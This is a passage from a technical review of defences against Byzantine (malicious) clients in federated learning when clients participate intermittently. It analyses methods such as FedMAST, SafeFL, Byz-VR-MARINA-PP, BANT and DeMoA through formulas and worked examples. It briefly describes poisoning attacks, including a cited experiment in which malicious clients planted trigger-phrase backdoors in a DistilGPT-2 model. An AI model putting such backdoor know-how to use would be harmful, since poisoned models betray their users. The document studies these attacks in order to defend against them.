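Han and colleagues suggest storing each client's last model, so that the server has something to compare when the client returns. If the stored model is too old, or if the client has never taken part, the server uses the previous global model instead. They describe this as an extension that needs "some engineering efforts" and do not specify an age limit for stored models.

Comparing each client's model with the global model gives weak protection. The check uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and raises an alarm below 0.5. Every participating client starts from the global model, so its model will still resemble the global model unless its update is very large. An update shorter than 87% of the global model's length cannot bring the similarity below 0.5, whatever the update's direction. The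 check can catch a client that submits random weights, but not the small, repeated shifts of an ALIE attack.

An old stored model can also cause false alarms, because the global model may have changed considerably while the client was away. One flagged client triggers the second check for the whole round. If each of 50 honest participants has a 1% chance of being flagged, the second check runs in 39% of rounds, and the cutoff at half a standard deviation may then remove nearly a third of the participants.

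FedMAST limits its use of a client's history until the client has appeared often enough. A ranking score based on the client's past behaviour starts only after five appearances. Another score tracks gradual changes in the structure of a client's updates, and the server acts on it only after the client has made a minimum number of appearances. If fewer than five clients have reached that minimum, the server doesn't use this score to flag anyone. Until then, FedMAST relies mainly on comparisons within the round and with previously accepted updates from all clients.

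This avoids judging newcomers on a history they do not have, but leaves many of them without that part of the protection. In a run of 200 rounds, a client with $\pi = 0.01$ has only about a 5% chance of appearing at least five times. Subramanian and colleagues report an average backdoor success rate of only 1.5% over complete 200-round runs. That average does not isolate the effect of the history-based scores, so an operator cannot use it to predict how well FedMAST would work when most clients are new. FedMAST also needs stable pseudonyms, so clients cannot participate fully anonymously.

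SafeFL can use its synthetic data to judge a client the first time the client appears. Its weakness is in the early rounds, when the server has to assume that the largest cluster is honest. In the test where 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 20 per round, Byzantine clients outnumber honest ones in about 0.85% of rounds. The chance that this happens at least once in the first 25 rounds is 19%. For the federation of 25 clients at $\pi=0.1$ described earlier, that chance is about 85%. SafeFL creates its synthetic data only once, so an early mistake can affect every later decision.

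Behfar and Mortier avoid relying on individual histories by training several models at once on different random groups of clients. If one model diverges from the others, the server suspects the clients that trained it. Let $p$ be the share of Byzantine clients, $\eta$ the step size, $s$ the number of clients per model and $v$ the total variance of a client's update, assumed equal for honest and Byzantine clients. The expected squared distance between two models after one round is then

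$$\frac{2\eta^2}{s}\left(p(1-p)\|\delta\|^2 + v\right).$$

The attack increases the distance, but often only slightly. With 10% of clients Byzantine and a shift as large as the normal spread of updates ($\|\delta\|^2 = v$), the increase is 9%. The part of the attack that moves all the models equally does not change the distance.

Dividing the participants into smaller groups also makes a Byzantine majority more likely in each group. If 20% of clients are Byzantine, they form a majority in about 0.06% of rounds of 20 participants. If the server divides the 20 participants among four models, each group of five has a Byzantine majority 5.8% of the time. To identify the responsible clients, the server still needs them to participate repeatedly, in different groups, because honest clients may have trained the suspicious model too.

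Behfar and Mortier report earlier and more reliable detection than with Flanders, a detector based on sequences of updates. They used the small language model DistilGPT-2 and up to 100 simulated clients. Honest clients trained on prompts from a common pool, such as "Once upon a time," and malicious ones added trigger phrases. Real users' texts probably differ much more, which would also make their models diverge.

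### Secure aggregation hides individual updates

All of these detectors examine individual updates or reports, which many federations want to keep private. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In a simple version, one client adds a secret random number to its update and another subtracts the same number from its own, so the two cancel in the sum. If five clients send the updates −9, 0.4, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the server receives only the total, −5. It cannot identify the client that sent −9, compute a median or run Krum.

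Bhaskar and colleagues mention two attempts to resolve the conflict. PEAR computes similarities between encrypted updates, and FedGT uses group testing. In group testing, the server examines the combined updates of groups of clients and infers which members are malicious. Larger groups protect privacy better but make detection harder. In a group of $g$ clients, one member's harmful shift moves the group's average by $1/g$ of the shift's size, while the noise in that average falls only to $1/\sqrt{g}$ of the noise in a single client's update. The server therefore needs about $g$ times as many observations of each client to reach the same certainty, even if the other members are honest and change every time.

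Intermittent participation multiplies the number of rounds needed to gather this evidence. For a client with $\pi = 0.1$, 25 observations take about 250 rounds with individual updates, and the equivalent evidence takes about 2,500 rounds with groups of ten.

Reported training errors reveal less than full updates, and Bhaskar and colleagues propose, as future work, combining their detector with secure aggregation. But their server multiplies each update by a weight based on the client's record, which it cannot do once the updates are summed. It would have to set the weights beforehand, and the protocol would have to ensure that Byzantine clients applied them.

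## Limiting the damage of a bad round: clipping and server-held data

When rounds are too small to guarantee an honest majority and clients return too rarely to build a history, the server can still limit how far a bad round moves the model. It can clip every update to a short length or test each one on data it holds before using it.

### Sending changes in the gradient

Clipping does little harm only if honest updates are short, and gradients from clients with different data can be long. Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, the method of Malinovsky and colleagues, avoids this problem by having clients mostly send changes in their gradients. The server keeps an estimate $g_t$ of the average honest gradient, and each round has two steps.

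1. The server moves the model to $x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma g_t$.
2. It then updates the estimate in one of two ways, chosen at random.
   - With a small probability $p$, the round is large. The server samples $s_L$ clients, and each honest one computes its gradient at $x_{t+1}$ on all its data. The robust aggregate of these gradients becomes $g_{t+1}$.
   - Otherwise the server samples only $s$ clients. Each honest one computes the gradient of the same random batch at $x_{t+1}$ and at $x_t$, and sends the difference. The server shortens any difference longer than $\lambda\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|$ to that length, applies a robust rule to the results and adds the outcome to $g_t$.

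The server has to do the clipping itself, because Byzantine clients could skip it.

The length limit comes from smoothness. If $L$ limits how fast the gradient of any single example can change, then for every honest client and every batch $\xi$

$$\left\|\nabla \ell(x_{t+1},\xi) - \nabla \ell(x_t,\xi)\right\| \le L\,\|x_{t+1}-x_t\| .$$

With $\lambda = L$, clipping therefore leaves every honest difference unchanged, however unusual the client's data, and limits a Byzantine difference to the maximum length an honest one could have. As training converges and the steps get shorter, this limit shrinks too.

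### One step in numbers

In the earlier example, nine-tenths of clients have their best value at 0 and the rest at 10. A client's gradient is $x - c$, where $c$ is its best value, so $L = 1$ and the average gradient is $x - 1$. The model is at 2, the step size is 0.1, and the last large round gave the correct gradient estimate, 1. The model moves to 1.9, a step of length 0.1.

A client with $c=0$ now has a gradient of 1.9 instead of 2, and a client with $c=10$ has −8.1 instead of −8, so both send the change, −0.1. The estimate becomes 0.9, which is exactly right, even if the sample contains no client from the minority. If all the participants are Byzantine and send 9,000,000, the server clips each value to 0.1 and the estimate becomes 1.1. The next step then has length 0.11 instead of 0.09. Under the median or Krum without clipping, the same round would have moved the model by 900,000.

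The error stays in the estimate until the next large round, and several bad rounds in a row compound it because a longer estimate means a longer step, which allows longer differences. In the example, the estimate can grow by 10% per bad round, reaching 2.6 times its original length after ten. The theory therefore requires smaller steps if large rounds are rare.

### The guarantee

Suppose clients do not compress their messages and the large rounds are big enough. Up to a numerical constant in the last term, the theorem then states that

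$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla F(\hat x)\right\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{2\Phi_0}{\gamma(T+1)} + \frac{\kappa\zeta^2}{p},$$

where $\hat x$ is a model picked at random from the run and $\Phi_0$ measures how far the starting model and the starting estimate are from their targets. There is no lasting term in the gradient noise $\sigma^2$, unlike in FedRo's bound, because large rounds use exact gradients and the noise in the differences shrinks with the steps. If all clients have the same data, $\zeta^2$ is zero and the method converges fully, even if the server samples a single client in each small round and that client is sometimes Byzantine.

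The step size must be at most $1/(L(1+\sqrt{A}))$. For a rule whose output is never longer than its longest input, exposed rounds contribute $24P/p^2$ to $A$, where $P$ is the probability that a small round is exposed. With one participant per small round, 20% of clients Byzantine and $p = 0.1$, this contribution alone limits the step size to about $1/(23L)$. With $p = 0.01$ the limit is $1/(220L)$, so training needs roughly ten times as many rounds.

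Malinovsky and colleagues also prove a faster rate under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the model's error is far above its minimum. The error then falls by a constant factor per round until it reaches a level determined by heterogeneity.

### What a large round needs

The server does not clip in large rounds, so Byzantine clients must never exceed the tolerated share in one. If the rule tolerates a share $\delta$, the theorem requires

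$$s_L \ge \frac{b}{\delta}, \qquad \delta < \frac12 .$$

Data and Diggavi imposed the same kind of condition on every round, but here it applies only to a fraction $p$ of rounds. It is still demanding. In the earlier example of a million phones, 100,000 of them Byzantine, a large round needs more than 200,000 participants. With $p = 0.001$, these large rounds raise the average number of participants per round by only about 200, but the bound on the lasting error is then a multiple of $1{,}000\,\kappa\zeta^2$.

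Allouah and colleagues criticise the method because its error grows as large rounds become rarer. The error bound does grow this way, but Malinovsky and colleagues note that it matches the earlier bound for Byz-VR-MARINA, in which every client takes part, so the factor $1/p$ does not come from partial participation. The factor may come partly from the proof. A large round introduces an error of about $\kappa\zeta^2$, and the small rounds carry it forward until the next large round replaces it, which does not by itself multiply the error by $1/p$.

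Large rounds are rare when most clients are offline. In the federation of 25 clients with 5 Byzantine and $\pi = 0.1$, a large round needs at least 11 participants, and only about one round in 86,000 has that many. The server could instead keep the model fixed and collect gradients until 11 different clients have replied, which would take about as long as six rounds. With the million phones, the server would have to keep the model fixed for hours, because Google's system had at most 10,000 phones taking part at once.

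Sizing large rounds with FedRo's formula would require fewer participants. A few dozen are enough if 10% or 20% of clients are Byzantine, but there is a small risk that an unclipped round is exposed. The theorem of Malinovsky and colleagues does not cover this shortcut. It also assumes that the server samples clients uniformly, and their paper leaves other patterns of participation to future work. If Byzantine clients are always online and honest ones rarely are, most small rounds may be exposed, and the estimate will drift until the next large round corrects it.

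### Testing the method

Malinovsky and colleagues first tested the method on logistic regression with the standard a9a dataset, against an attack they call shift-back. There were 15 honest and 5 Byzantine clients, and the server sampled 4 of the 20 per round. By the hypergeometric distribution, Byzantine clients outnumber honest ones in about 3.2% of such rounds. They behave honestly except in those rounds, when they send the vector from the current model back to the starting one.

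The model stayed near its starting point without clipping, but its error fell steadily towards zero when clipping was used. For the same amount of computation, sampling 20% of clients with clipping made faster progress than using all clients. Changing the multiplier $\lambda$ affected the speed of convergence but did not prevent it.

This test suits the method well. Every client could use the whole dataset, so $\zeta^2$ was zero and the disputed error term vanished. The attackers did nothing in rounds where they lacked a majority, and they did not try to exploit clipping.

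Otsuka and colleagues object that the method needs large batches and that clipping introduces bias. Large batches are a bigger problem for a hospital with 20,000 records than for a phone with a few hundred examples, because each large round uses all of a client's data. Without compression, clipping at the correct $L$ introduces no bias, but nobody knows $L$ for a large neural network, and a multiplier that is too small will shorten honest clients' differences.

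Compression makes the clipping limit harder to choose. If clients send a random 1% of the coordinates and multiply them by 100 to keep the average correct, an honest message can be 100 times as long as the original difference. The server can raise the limit a hundredfold to avoid clipping honest messages, but an all-Byzantine round can then do up to 100 times as much damage. With the lower limit in the main theorem, the server clips some honest messages.

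### Clipping for any robust method

For neural networks, Malinovsky and colleagues did not use the method they had analysed, because this kind of variance reduction works poorly there. They used a heuristic that adds clipping to any robust method. Clients send their usual vectors $v_i$, such as gradients or momenta, and the server computes

$$g_t = g_{t-1} + A\big(\{\operatorname{clip}_{\lambda_t}(v_i - g_{t-1})\}\big), \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda\,\|x_t - x_{t-1}\| .$$

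This resembles centred clipping around the previous aggregate, except that the radius shrinks with the model's steps and a robust rule replaces the average.

They tested clipping on handwritten digits with 20 clients that held different data, 5 of them malicious. Clients used momentum, and the server used the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, each with bucketing. Under ALIE, label flipping, bit flipping (which sends corrupted gradients) and shift-back, the clipped version did at least as well as the unclipped one. Neither median withstood shift-back without clipping.

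The heuristic has no convergence proof, and the smoothness argument doesn't apply to it because the difference $v_i - g_{t-1}$ contains the client's noise and heterogeneity, which do not shrink with the step. In the numerical example, the model has moved to 1.9 and the estimate is 1. Majority clients send 1.9 and minority clients send −8.1, so the differences are 0.9 and −9.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the server clips them to 0.1 and −0.1, which results in a majority vote. Even if the server averages the clipped values, the estimate rises towards the majority's 1.9, although the correct value is 0.9.

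The radius can also shrink too far. The last step had length $\gamma\|g_{t-1}\|$, so under any rule whose output is no longer than its longest input, one round can change the estimate by at most a fraction $\lambda\gamma$ of its length, or 10% here. If the estimate reaches zero, the model stops moving and the radius becomes zero, so no later update can restart training. In Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, the next large round would restart it.

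### Comparing updates with the server's own

The other approach compares each client's update with one the server computes, rather than with other clients' updates. In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues published in 2021, the server computes an update $u_0$ from a small set of trusted examples. It gives each client a trust score equal to the cosine similarity between $u_i$ and $u_0$, or zero if the similarity is negative, so updates that point away from $u_0$ are ignored. It then rescales every update to the length of $u_0$, so that clients can't gain influence by sending longer updates, and takes the average weighted by the scores.

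In *Bant* (2026), Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues ask instead whether an update improves the model on the server's data. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, contains the proofs and further experiments. The server holds $N$ labelled examples, and the model's average error on them is the trial function $\hat f$. For each update the server computes the improvement

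$$\theta_i = \hat f(x_t) - \hat f(x_t + u_i) .$$

BANT, short for "Byzantine antidote", turns these improvements into trust scores:

$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_i + \alpha\,\frac{\max(\theta_i,0)}{\sum_j \max(\theta_j,0)} .$$

The new model is $x_t$ plus the weighted sum of the updates with positive $\theta_i$. The old score helps an honest client whose latest batch gave a poor update. It also lets a Byzantine client keep a score it earned earlier, so BANT ignores any update that does not reduce the trial error in the current round.

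Suppose the model is at 0, the trial function is $(x-1)^2/2$, three Byzantine clients each send −9, and two honest clients send 1.1 and 1.2. The median would move the model by −9. That update raises the error on the trial function from 0.5 to 50, so its score is zero. The honest updates reduce the error by 0.495 and 0.48. With $\alpha = 1$ they receive weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and the model moves to 1.15.

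In a variant called AutoBANT, the server searches for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that minimize the trial error of the combined update. In the example, the server could reach the optimum exactly by giving 99% of the weight to 1.1 and 1% to one of the updates of −9. This does no harm on the trial function, but it shows why AutoBANT does not always exclude Byzantine clients completely. A third variant, SimBANT, scores each client by its model's predictions on the trial data.

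### Why one honest participant is enough

The proof for AutoBANT compares the weighting the server chooses with one that gives equal weight to all honest participants and none to the others. The server does not know which weighting that is, but it is among the available options, so the chosen weighting must do at least as well on the trial function. Byzantine updates only add options to the search, so their number does not matter.

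For partial participation, Molodtsov and colleagues let the set of participants differ in every round. Their theorem requires at least one honest participant each time and allows the server to be that participant, using its own data. If the server finds the best weights exactly, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{4\Delta_0}{\gamma T} + \frac{6L\gamma\sigma^2}{h} + 3\zeta_{\max}^2 + 4\varepsilon_N .$$

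Here $\Delta_0$ is the starting model's excess trial error, $h$ is the smallest number of honest participants in any round, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the error from using only $N$ trial examples, which falls roughly as $1/N$. The constant $\zeta_{\max}^2$ bounds the squared distance between the average gradient and each honest client's gradient, so it is stricter than $\zeta^2$. If the server finds the weights only to within an error $e$ on the trial function, the bound gains a term $4e/\gamma$.

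This guarantee does not require uniform sampling, equal availability or a fixed set of Byzantine clients. In the federation of 25 clients at $\pi = 0.1$, all honest clients are absent in 12% of rounds, and the theorem still applies if the server contributes a gradient. The noise term then has $h = 1$, so rounds with more honest clients do not improve the bound.

The drawback is the term $3\zeta_{\max}^2$, which stays the same however many clients are Byzantine, even if none are. FedRo's lasting error, by contrast, becomes small when few clients are Byzantine and each round includes many clients.

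Molodtsov and colleagues prove the partial-participation result only for AutoBANT and expect the same technique to work for BANT. For BANT with full participation, their bound requires a convex trial function, and its first term is larger by a factor of $n/(\alpha G)$, where $G$ is the smallest number of honest clients in any round. If one client in ten is honest and $\alpha = 0.5$, this factor is 20.

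### Accuracy under Byzantine majorities

Molodtsov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds with 10 clients. Each client held 5,000 images, and the server held 500. The table shows test accuracy, with the share of Byzantine clients in brackets. Random guessing scores 10%.

| Method | No attack | Sign flipping (60%) | Random gradients (50%) | Inner-product manipulation (70%) | ALIE (40%) | Inner-product manipulation (50%) |
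|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 83.2% |
| Centred clipping with nearest-neighbour mixing | 91.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 92.3% |
| FLTrust | 76.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 51.9% |
| BANT | 86.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 72.5% | 85.6% | 75.1% |
| AutoBANT | 90.6% | 78.3% | 89.8% | 66.6% | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| SimBANT | 90.9% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 62.3% | 87.8% | 82.7% |

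The three new methods kept working when most clients were Byzantine, as the theory predicts, but they were not always the best choice. When half of the clients manipulated inner products, clipping with mixing reached 92%.

In a second experiment, closer to practice, five hospitals with 10,000 to 20,000 heart recordings each trained a shared model to detect atrial fibrillation. The server's trial data were 100 recordings from a public dataset. Molodtsov and colleagues measured performance by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. BANT scored 0.953 without an attack and between 0.946 and 0.956 under four attacks, one of which involved four of the five hospitals. Centred clipping fell to 0.08 under that attack.

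The comparisons with older methods are less reliable. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute FLTrust's collapse to its dependence on an honest majority, but FLTrust scores each client's update only against the server's. A flipped update should point away from the server's and score zero, so FLTrust's 10% accuracy under sign flipping suggests a problem with the implementation or its settings. Byz-VR-MARINA scored 10% on CIFAR-10 even without an attack, so its results don't measure its robustness.

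Zeno, a 2019 method that also uses server data, did badly on the heart recordings when set to discard two clients, but about as well as BANT when set to discard three. BANT's main advantage over Zeno in this test is therefore that the operator does not have to guess the number of Byzantine clients.

Some of the reported figures also conflict. In the results for another heart condition, premature ventricular complexes, seven of the twelve methods have identical scores under label flipping and sign flipping. AutoBANT's accuracy under ALIE is 88% in the main results and 72% in a separate test with the same number of optimisation steps.

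Molodtsov and colleagues describe no experiments in which clients miss rounds, so only the theorem supports the extension to partial participation. They also omit a baseline trained only on the server's data, which would show how much the few honest clients contributed.

### What the server's data must contain

The server seems to need little data. On CIFAR-10, BANT and SimBANT trained stably with 100 trial images, whereas AutoBANT failed with 100 and was erratic with up to 200. Testing every update makes rounds longer. With ten clients, an average round took 29 seconds with BANT and 49 with AutoBANT, compared with 18 with plain averaging. The server also has to see individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

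Which clients the server's data comes from matters more than how much data it holds. Suppose all its examples come from the nine-tenths of clients whose best value is 0. When the model is at 0, every update from the minority raises the trial error and receives no weight, so the model never approaches the correct average of 1. This happens even if all clients are honest and present in every round. If a tenth of the examples come from the minority instead, the trial error is lowest when the model is at 1.

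Molodtsov and colleagues criticise earlier methods for requiring a representative sample of all clients' data, which is hard to obtain without giving up the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. Their own assumption is weaker, since the server's data need only resemble the clients' data, but any difference adds to the lasting error. Public data may be close enough for heart recordings, but for private messages in many languages, an operator may have no suitable examples from the groups whose phones are rarely online. SafeFL's synthetic examples need no collected data, but they reflect only the clients that trained the early global models.

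Trust scores can also miss backdoors, because an update that plants one can still improve the model on ordinary inputs. Such an update receives a positive score unless the server's examples contain the trigger. These experiments did not include backdoor attacks.

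## Reusing stored updates, buffering and asynchronous aggregation

A server that stores each client's last update can reuse it when the client is absent. Every aggregate then includes every client, so the number of Byzantine inputs no longer depends on which clients happen to participate, but some inputs are out of date. A server can also collect updates over several rounds before changing the model, or abandon rounds and process each update as it arrives.

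### Averaging over everyone, present or absent

MIFA, short for memory-augmented impatient federated averaging, comes from *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The server stores one update $u_i$ for each client. Participants replace their stored updates in each round, absent clients keep their old ones, and the server averages all $n$:

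$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma_s\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i .$$

MIFA removes the bias that unequal availability causes. In the earlier example, the best value is 10 for a tenth of clients and 0 for the rest, so the correct average is 1. When the first group is present half as often as the rest, federated averaging moves toward 0.53. MIFA settles at 1 because every average includes one update from each client, however often that client reports.

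Gu and colleagues prove convergence without assuming any particular pattern of absences. The speed depends on how many rounds clients miss, and they say that its dependence on the longest absence may come from their method of proof. The review *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes their tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 100 devices, each holding only two classes. MIFA converged faster than three versions of federated averaging. Availability was independent from round to round, so the tests did not include the long, correlated absences that the theory allows.

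MIFA has no defence against Byzantine clients, and its memory prolongs the harm from a single bad update. Suppose the five clients of the first example send −9, 0.4, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the Byzantine client, which sent −9, is then absent for 50 rounds. If the honest updates stay the same, MIFA moves the model by −1 in each of those rounds. Under ordinary averaging, the Byzantine client would do harm only in the round it attended.

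### DeMoA: a robust rule over stored momenta

DeMoA (delayed momentum aggregation), which Otsuka and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces MIFA's average with a robust rule and its stored updates with client momenta. The server invites each client with probability $\pi$. It keeps a record $m_i$ for every client and changes it in each round:

$$m_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\alpha\pi)\,m_i + \alpha\,g_i & \text{if client } i \text{ takes part,}\\ (1-\alpha\pi)\,m_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

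Here $g_i$ is the client's new gradient and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight it receives. The server then applies a robust rule $A$ to all the records, old and new, and moves the model with step size $\eta$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,A(m_1,\dots,m_n).$$

The Byzantine share of the inputs is $\beta = b/n$ in every round, regardless of which clients participate. In the federation of 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, with $\pi = 0.1$, about 7.4% of rounds have a Byzantine majority among the participants, but the aggregation rule always receives 20 honest records and 5 Byzantine ones.

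Ordinary client momentum behaves differently when participation is random, so the records of absent clients shrink too. A client adds $\alpha g_i$ to its record in a fraction $\pi$ of rounds, which is $\alpha\pi g_i$ per round on average. Shrinking every record by a fraction $\alpha\pi$ each round balances these additions, so if a client's gradient is constant, its record averages exactly that gradient.

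The table follows one client with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.1$, which give a shrinking factor of 0.95. The client's record starts at 1. The client misses ten rounds, then takes part in the next two. "Kept" means ordinary client momentum, which leaves the record unchanged while the client is away. In the last two columns, the client's true gradient drops to 0.2 as soon as the client leaves.

| Moment | Gradient stays 1: kept | Gradient stays 1: DeMoA | Gradient drops to 0.2: kept | Gradient drops to 0.2: DeMoA |
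|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the absence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After 5 missed rounds | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| After 10 missed rounds | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| After taking part once | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| After taking part again | 1.00 | 1.52 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

If a client's gradient has shrunk a lot, DeMoA's record is closer to the true gradient than the kept record is during the client's absence, but it adjusts more slowly when the client returns. If the gradient has not changed, the kept record is exactly right throughout, while DeMoA's is too small during the absence and too large after the client appears twice in a row.

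### How much variance the shrinking saves

Otsuka and colleagues justify the shrinking by comparing variances. Let $r$ be 1 if the client takes part and 0 if it does not. DeMoA's new record is $(1-\alpha\pi)m_i + \alpha r g_i$, and the kept version's is $(1-\alpha r)m_i + \alpha r g_i$. Both have the same expected value,

$$(1-\alpha\pi)\,m_i + \alpha\pi\,\nabla F_i(x),$$

but in the kept version the weight of the old record is random too. For DeMoA, they show that the variance added in one round is at most

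$$\alpha^2\pi\sigma^2 + \alpha^2\pi(1-\pi)\|\nabla F_i(x)\|^2 .$$

Their bound for the kept version has an extra term, $\alpha^2\pi(1-\pi)\|m_i\|^2$, and they present this term as the saving.

The comparison is misleading, because the bound for the kept version leaves out the product of $m_i$ and $\nabla F_i(x)$. Subtracting the expected value from the kept version's new record gives

$$\alpha r\,\big(g_i-\nabla F_i(x)\big) + \alpha(r-\pi)\big(\nabla F_i(x) - m_i\big),$$

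so its variance is at most

$$\alpha^2\pi\sigma^2 + \alpha^2\pi(1-\pi)\|\nabla F_i(x) - m_i\|^2 .$$

When the stored record equals the current gradient, the second term is zero, whereas DeMoA's is at its full size. DeMoA's bound is smaller only when $\|m_i\|^2$ is greater than $2\langle m_i, \nabla F_i(x)\rangle$. If both vectors point the same way, the gradient must have fallen to less than half the length of the record.

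Shrinking therefore helps when gradients fall quickly or change direction. It adds noise when a client's gradient is steady, as it will be late in training if the client has unusual data, because its own gradient does not vanish at the best shared model. Consider a client with a constant gradient and no gradient noise. The kept record never changes, while the variance of DeMoA's record settles at

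$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{2-\alpha\pi}\,\|\nabla F_i\|^2 .$$

For $\pi = 0.1$, this is a standard deviation of 69% of the gradient's length with $\alpha = 1$ and 21% with $\alpha = 0.1$. Honest clients with identical data can therefore have quite different records just because they participated at different times, and a robust rule's permitted error grows with these differences. The experiments do not include the kept version, so they do not show which version is better in practice.

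### What the theorem guarantees

The proof uses a slightly different criterion from $(s,f,\kappa)$-robustness, requiring the rule's expected squared error to be at most $c\beta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest inputs. The variance of a set of vectors is half their average squared pairwise distance, so $\kappa$ corresponds roughly to $2c\beta$.

Heterogeneity may grow with the overall gradient. The average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average may be as large as $\zeta^2 + B^2\|\nabla F\|^2$. Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most

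$$60\,c\beta\zeta^2 + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi T}}\right).$$

The lasting error is of the order of $\beta\zeta^2$, as it is when every client takes part. Less frequent participation does not raise this error, but it slows training because the bound's second term depends on $\pi T$, the average number of times each client takes part. Unlike FedRo's bound, DeMoA's bound has no lasting term in the gradient noise $\sigma^2$ for clients that come back.

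An earlier version of the work contradicts this result. It analysed the kept version, found a lasting error of order $\beta\zeta^2/\pi$ and included a theorem that no algorithm could avoid the factor $1/\pi$. The later result is more plausible, because a server could hold the model fixed until it had heard from every client and then aggregate as if all of them had been present. With 25 clients and $\pi = 0.1$, this would take about 37 rounds on average, which would slow training greatly but would not raise the final error.

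The guarantee also limits the Byzantine share:

$$\beta < \min\left(\frac12,\; \frac{1}{60\,c\,\big(B^2+\alpha(1-\pi)\big)}\right).$$

The term $\alpha(1-\pi)$ reflects the timing differences described above, which act like extra heterogeneity. Otsuka and colleagues give an example with $c = 10$, $B = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, in which the limit is $1/(600(1-\pi))$. They call this mild because it stays above a fixed value, one client in 600, however rare participation becomes. At $\pi = 0.1$, the limit is one client in 540, while their experiments had one Byzantine client in five, over 100 times that proportion.

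For 25 clients with $f = 5$, the proven $\kappa$ for the trimmed mean is 2.7, which corresponds to a $c$ of about 7, so the constant in the example is not especially pessimistic.

A smaller $\alpha$ relaxes the limit. If $B = 0$ and $c = 10$, the theorem covers 5 Byzantine clients among 25 at $\pi = 0.1$ once $\alpha$ is below about 0.009. The proof ties $\alpha$ to the step size, which then has to be about $1/(10{,}000L)$. Each record then averages gradients over roughly the last 1,100 rounds, while the paper's experiment on handwritten digits lasted 300. If $B = 1$, no choice of $\alpha$ helps, and the limit is below one client in 600 even with full participation.

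### Experiments with 25 clients

Otsuka and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits for 300 rounds, with $\pi = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.1$, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with $\pi = 0.1$. Five of the 25 clients were Byzantine and used ALIE, bit flipping, inner-product manipulation, label flipping or mimicry. On the digits, the server aggregated updates with the median, Krum, the geometric median or centred clipping. The settings listed for CIFAR-10 include only centred clipping.

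The experimenters tested each attack with the data divided among clients in two ways. In the first, all clients had similar data. In the second, the examples were sorted by class and cut into 20 equal blocks, one for each honest client, so most clients held a single class. With the sorted data, the server averaged records in pairs (bucketing) before applying the robust rule.

DeMoA reached the highest final accuracy in most settings with centred clipping. The paper plots the results as curves averaged over three runs but gives no table of final accuracies, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The two standard methods collapsed early. Their curves for the digits at $\pi = 0.5$ end at the first Byzantine majority, so they do not show whether the models could have recovered.

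The third competitor was the clipping method of Malinovsky and colleagues, in the heuristic form that adds clipping to momentum. It tolerated rounds with a Byzantine majority but was less accurate than DeMoA. On the sorted data, its results varied widely between runs, and it sometimes failed completely. It also had the lowest accuracy of the four methods on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest clients, no attack and $\pi = 0.5$. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to the bias that clipping introduces. They tried clipping multipliers of 1, 10 and 100 and kept the best.

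This comparison does not cover Byz-VR-MARINA-PP itself, the version with a convergence proof. Byz-VR-MARINA-PP needs rounds with many clients throughout training, but it can use clients that never return because it needs no record of individual clients. DeMoA needs clients to return, but after the first round it can work with very few clients per round.

In the test without Byzantine clients, DeMoA was also more accurate than client momentum without stored records. Otsuka and colleagues suggest that reusing records has a regularising effect. A simpler explanation is that averaging the records of all 20 clients, rather than those of about ten participants, reduces the noise from sampling clients whose data differ, as it does in MIFA.

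DeMoA did badly with some of the other robust rules. The paper's explanation is that the participation rate and the Byzantine share together exceeded what those rules could tolerate. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the design, since the rule receives 20% Byzantine records at every participation rate. Even after bucketing in pairs, at most 5 of 13 inputs are harmful, still a minority. If the failures occurred on the sorted data, they could have happened because median-like rules tend to ignore clients with unusual data. Differences in timing could also have contributed.

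The reported momentum setting is ambiguous too. The paper sets $\alpha = 0.9$, which in its formula gives a new gradient a weight of 0.9 and the old record a weight of 0.1. A momentum of 0.9 more often means the reverse, which would make $\alpha = 0.1$. With $B = 0$, $c = 10$ and $\pi = 0.1$, the theorem's limit is 0.2% Byzantine clients if $\alpha = 0.9$ and 1.9% if $\alpha = 0.1$, so the experiments lie outside the guarantee either way.

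### Storage, first contact and old records

In a summary for general readers, Otsuka and colleagues mention hospitals, phones and banks as possible users. Storing a record for each client is much more practical for hospitals and banks than for phones. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so each record takes about 45 megabytes. Records for 25 clients take just over a gigabyte, but those for a million phones would take about 45 terabytes. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest compressing the records.

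The robust rule must also process all $n$ records in every round, even if only three have changed. Krum compares 300 pairs of records for 25 clients and about 500 billion pairs for a million clients. Like the other methods that examine individual updates, DeMoA cannot be used with ordinary secure aggregation.

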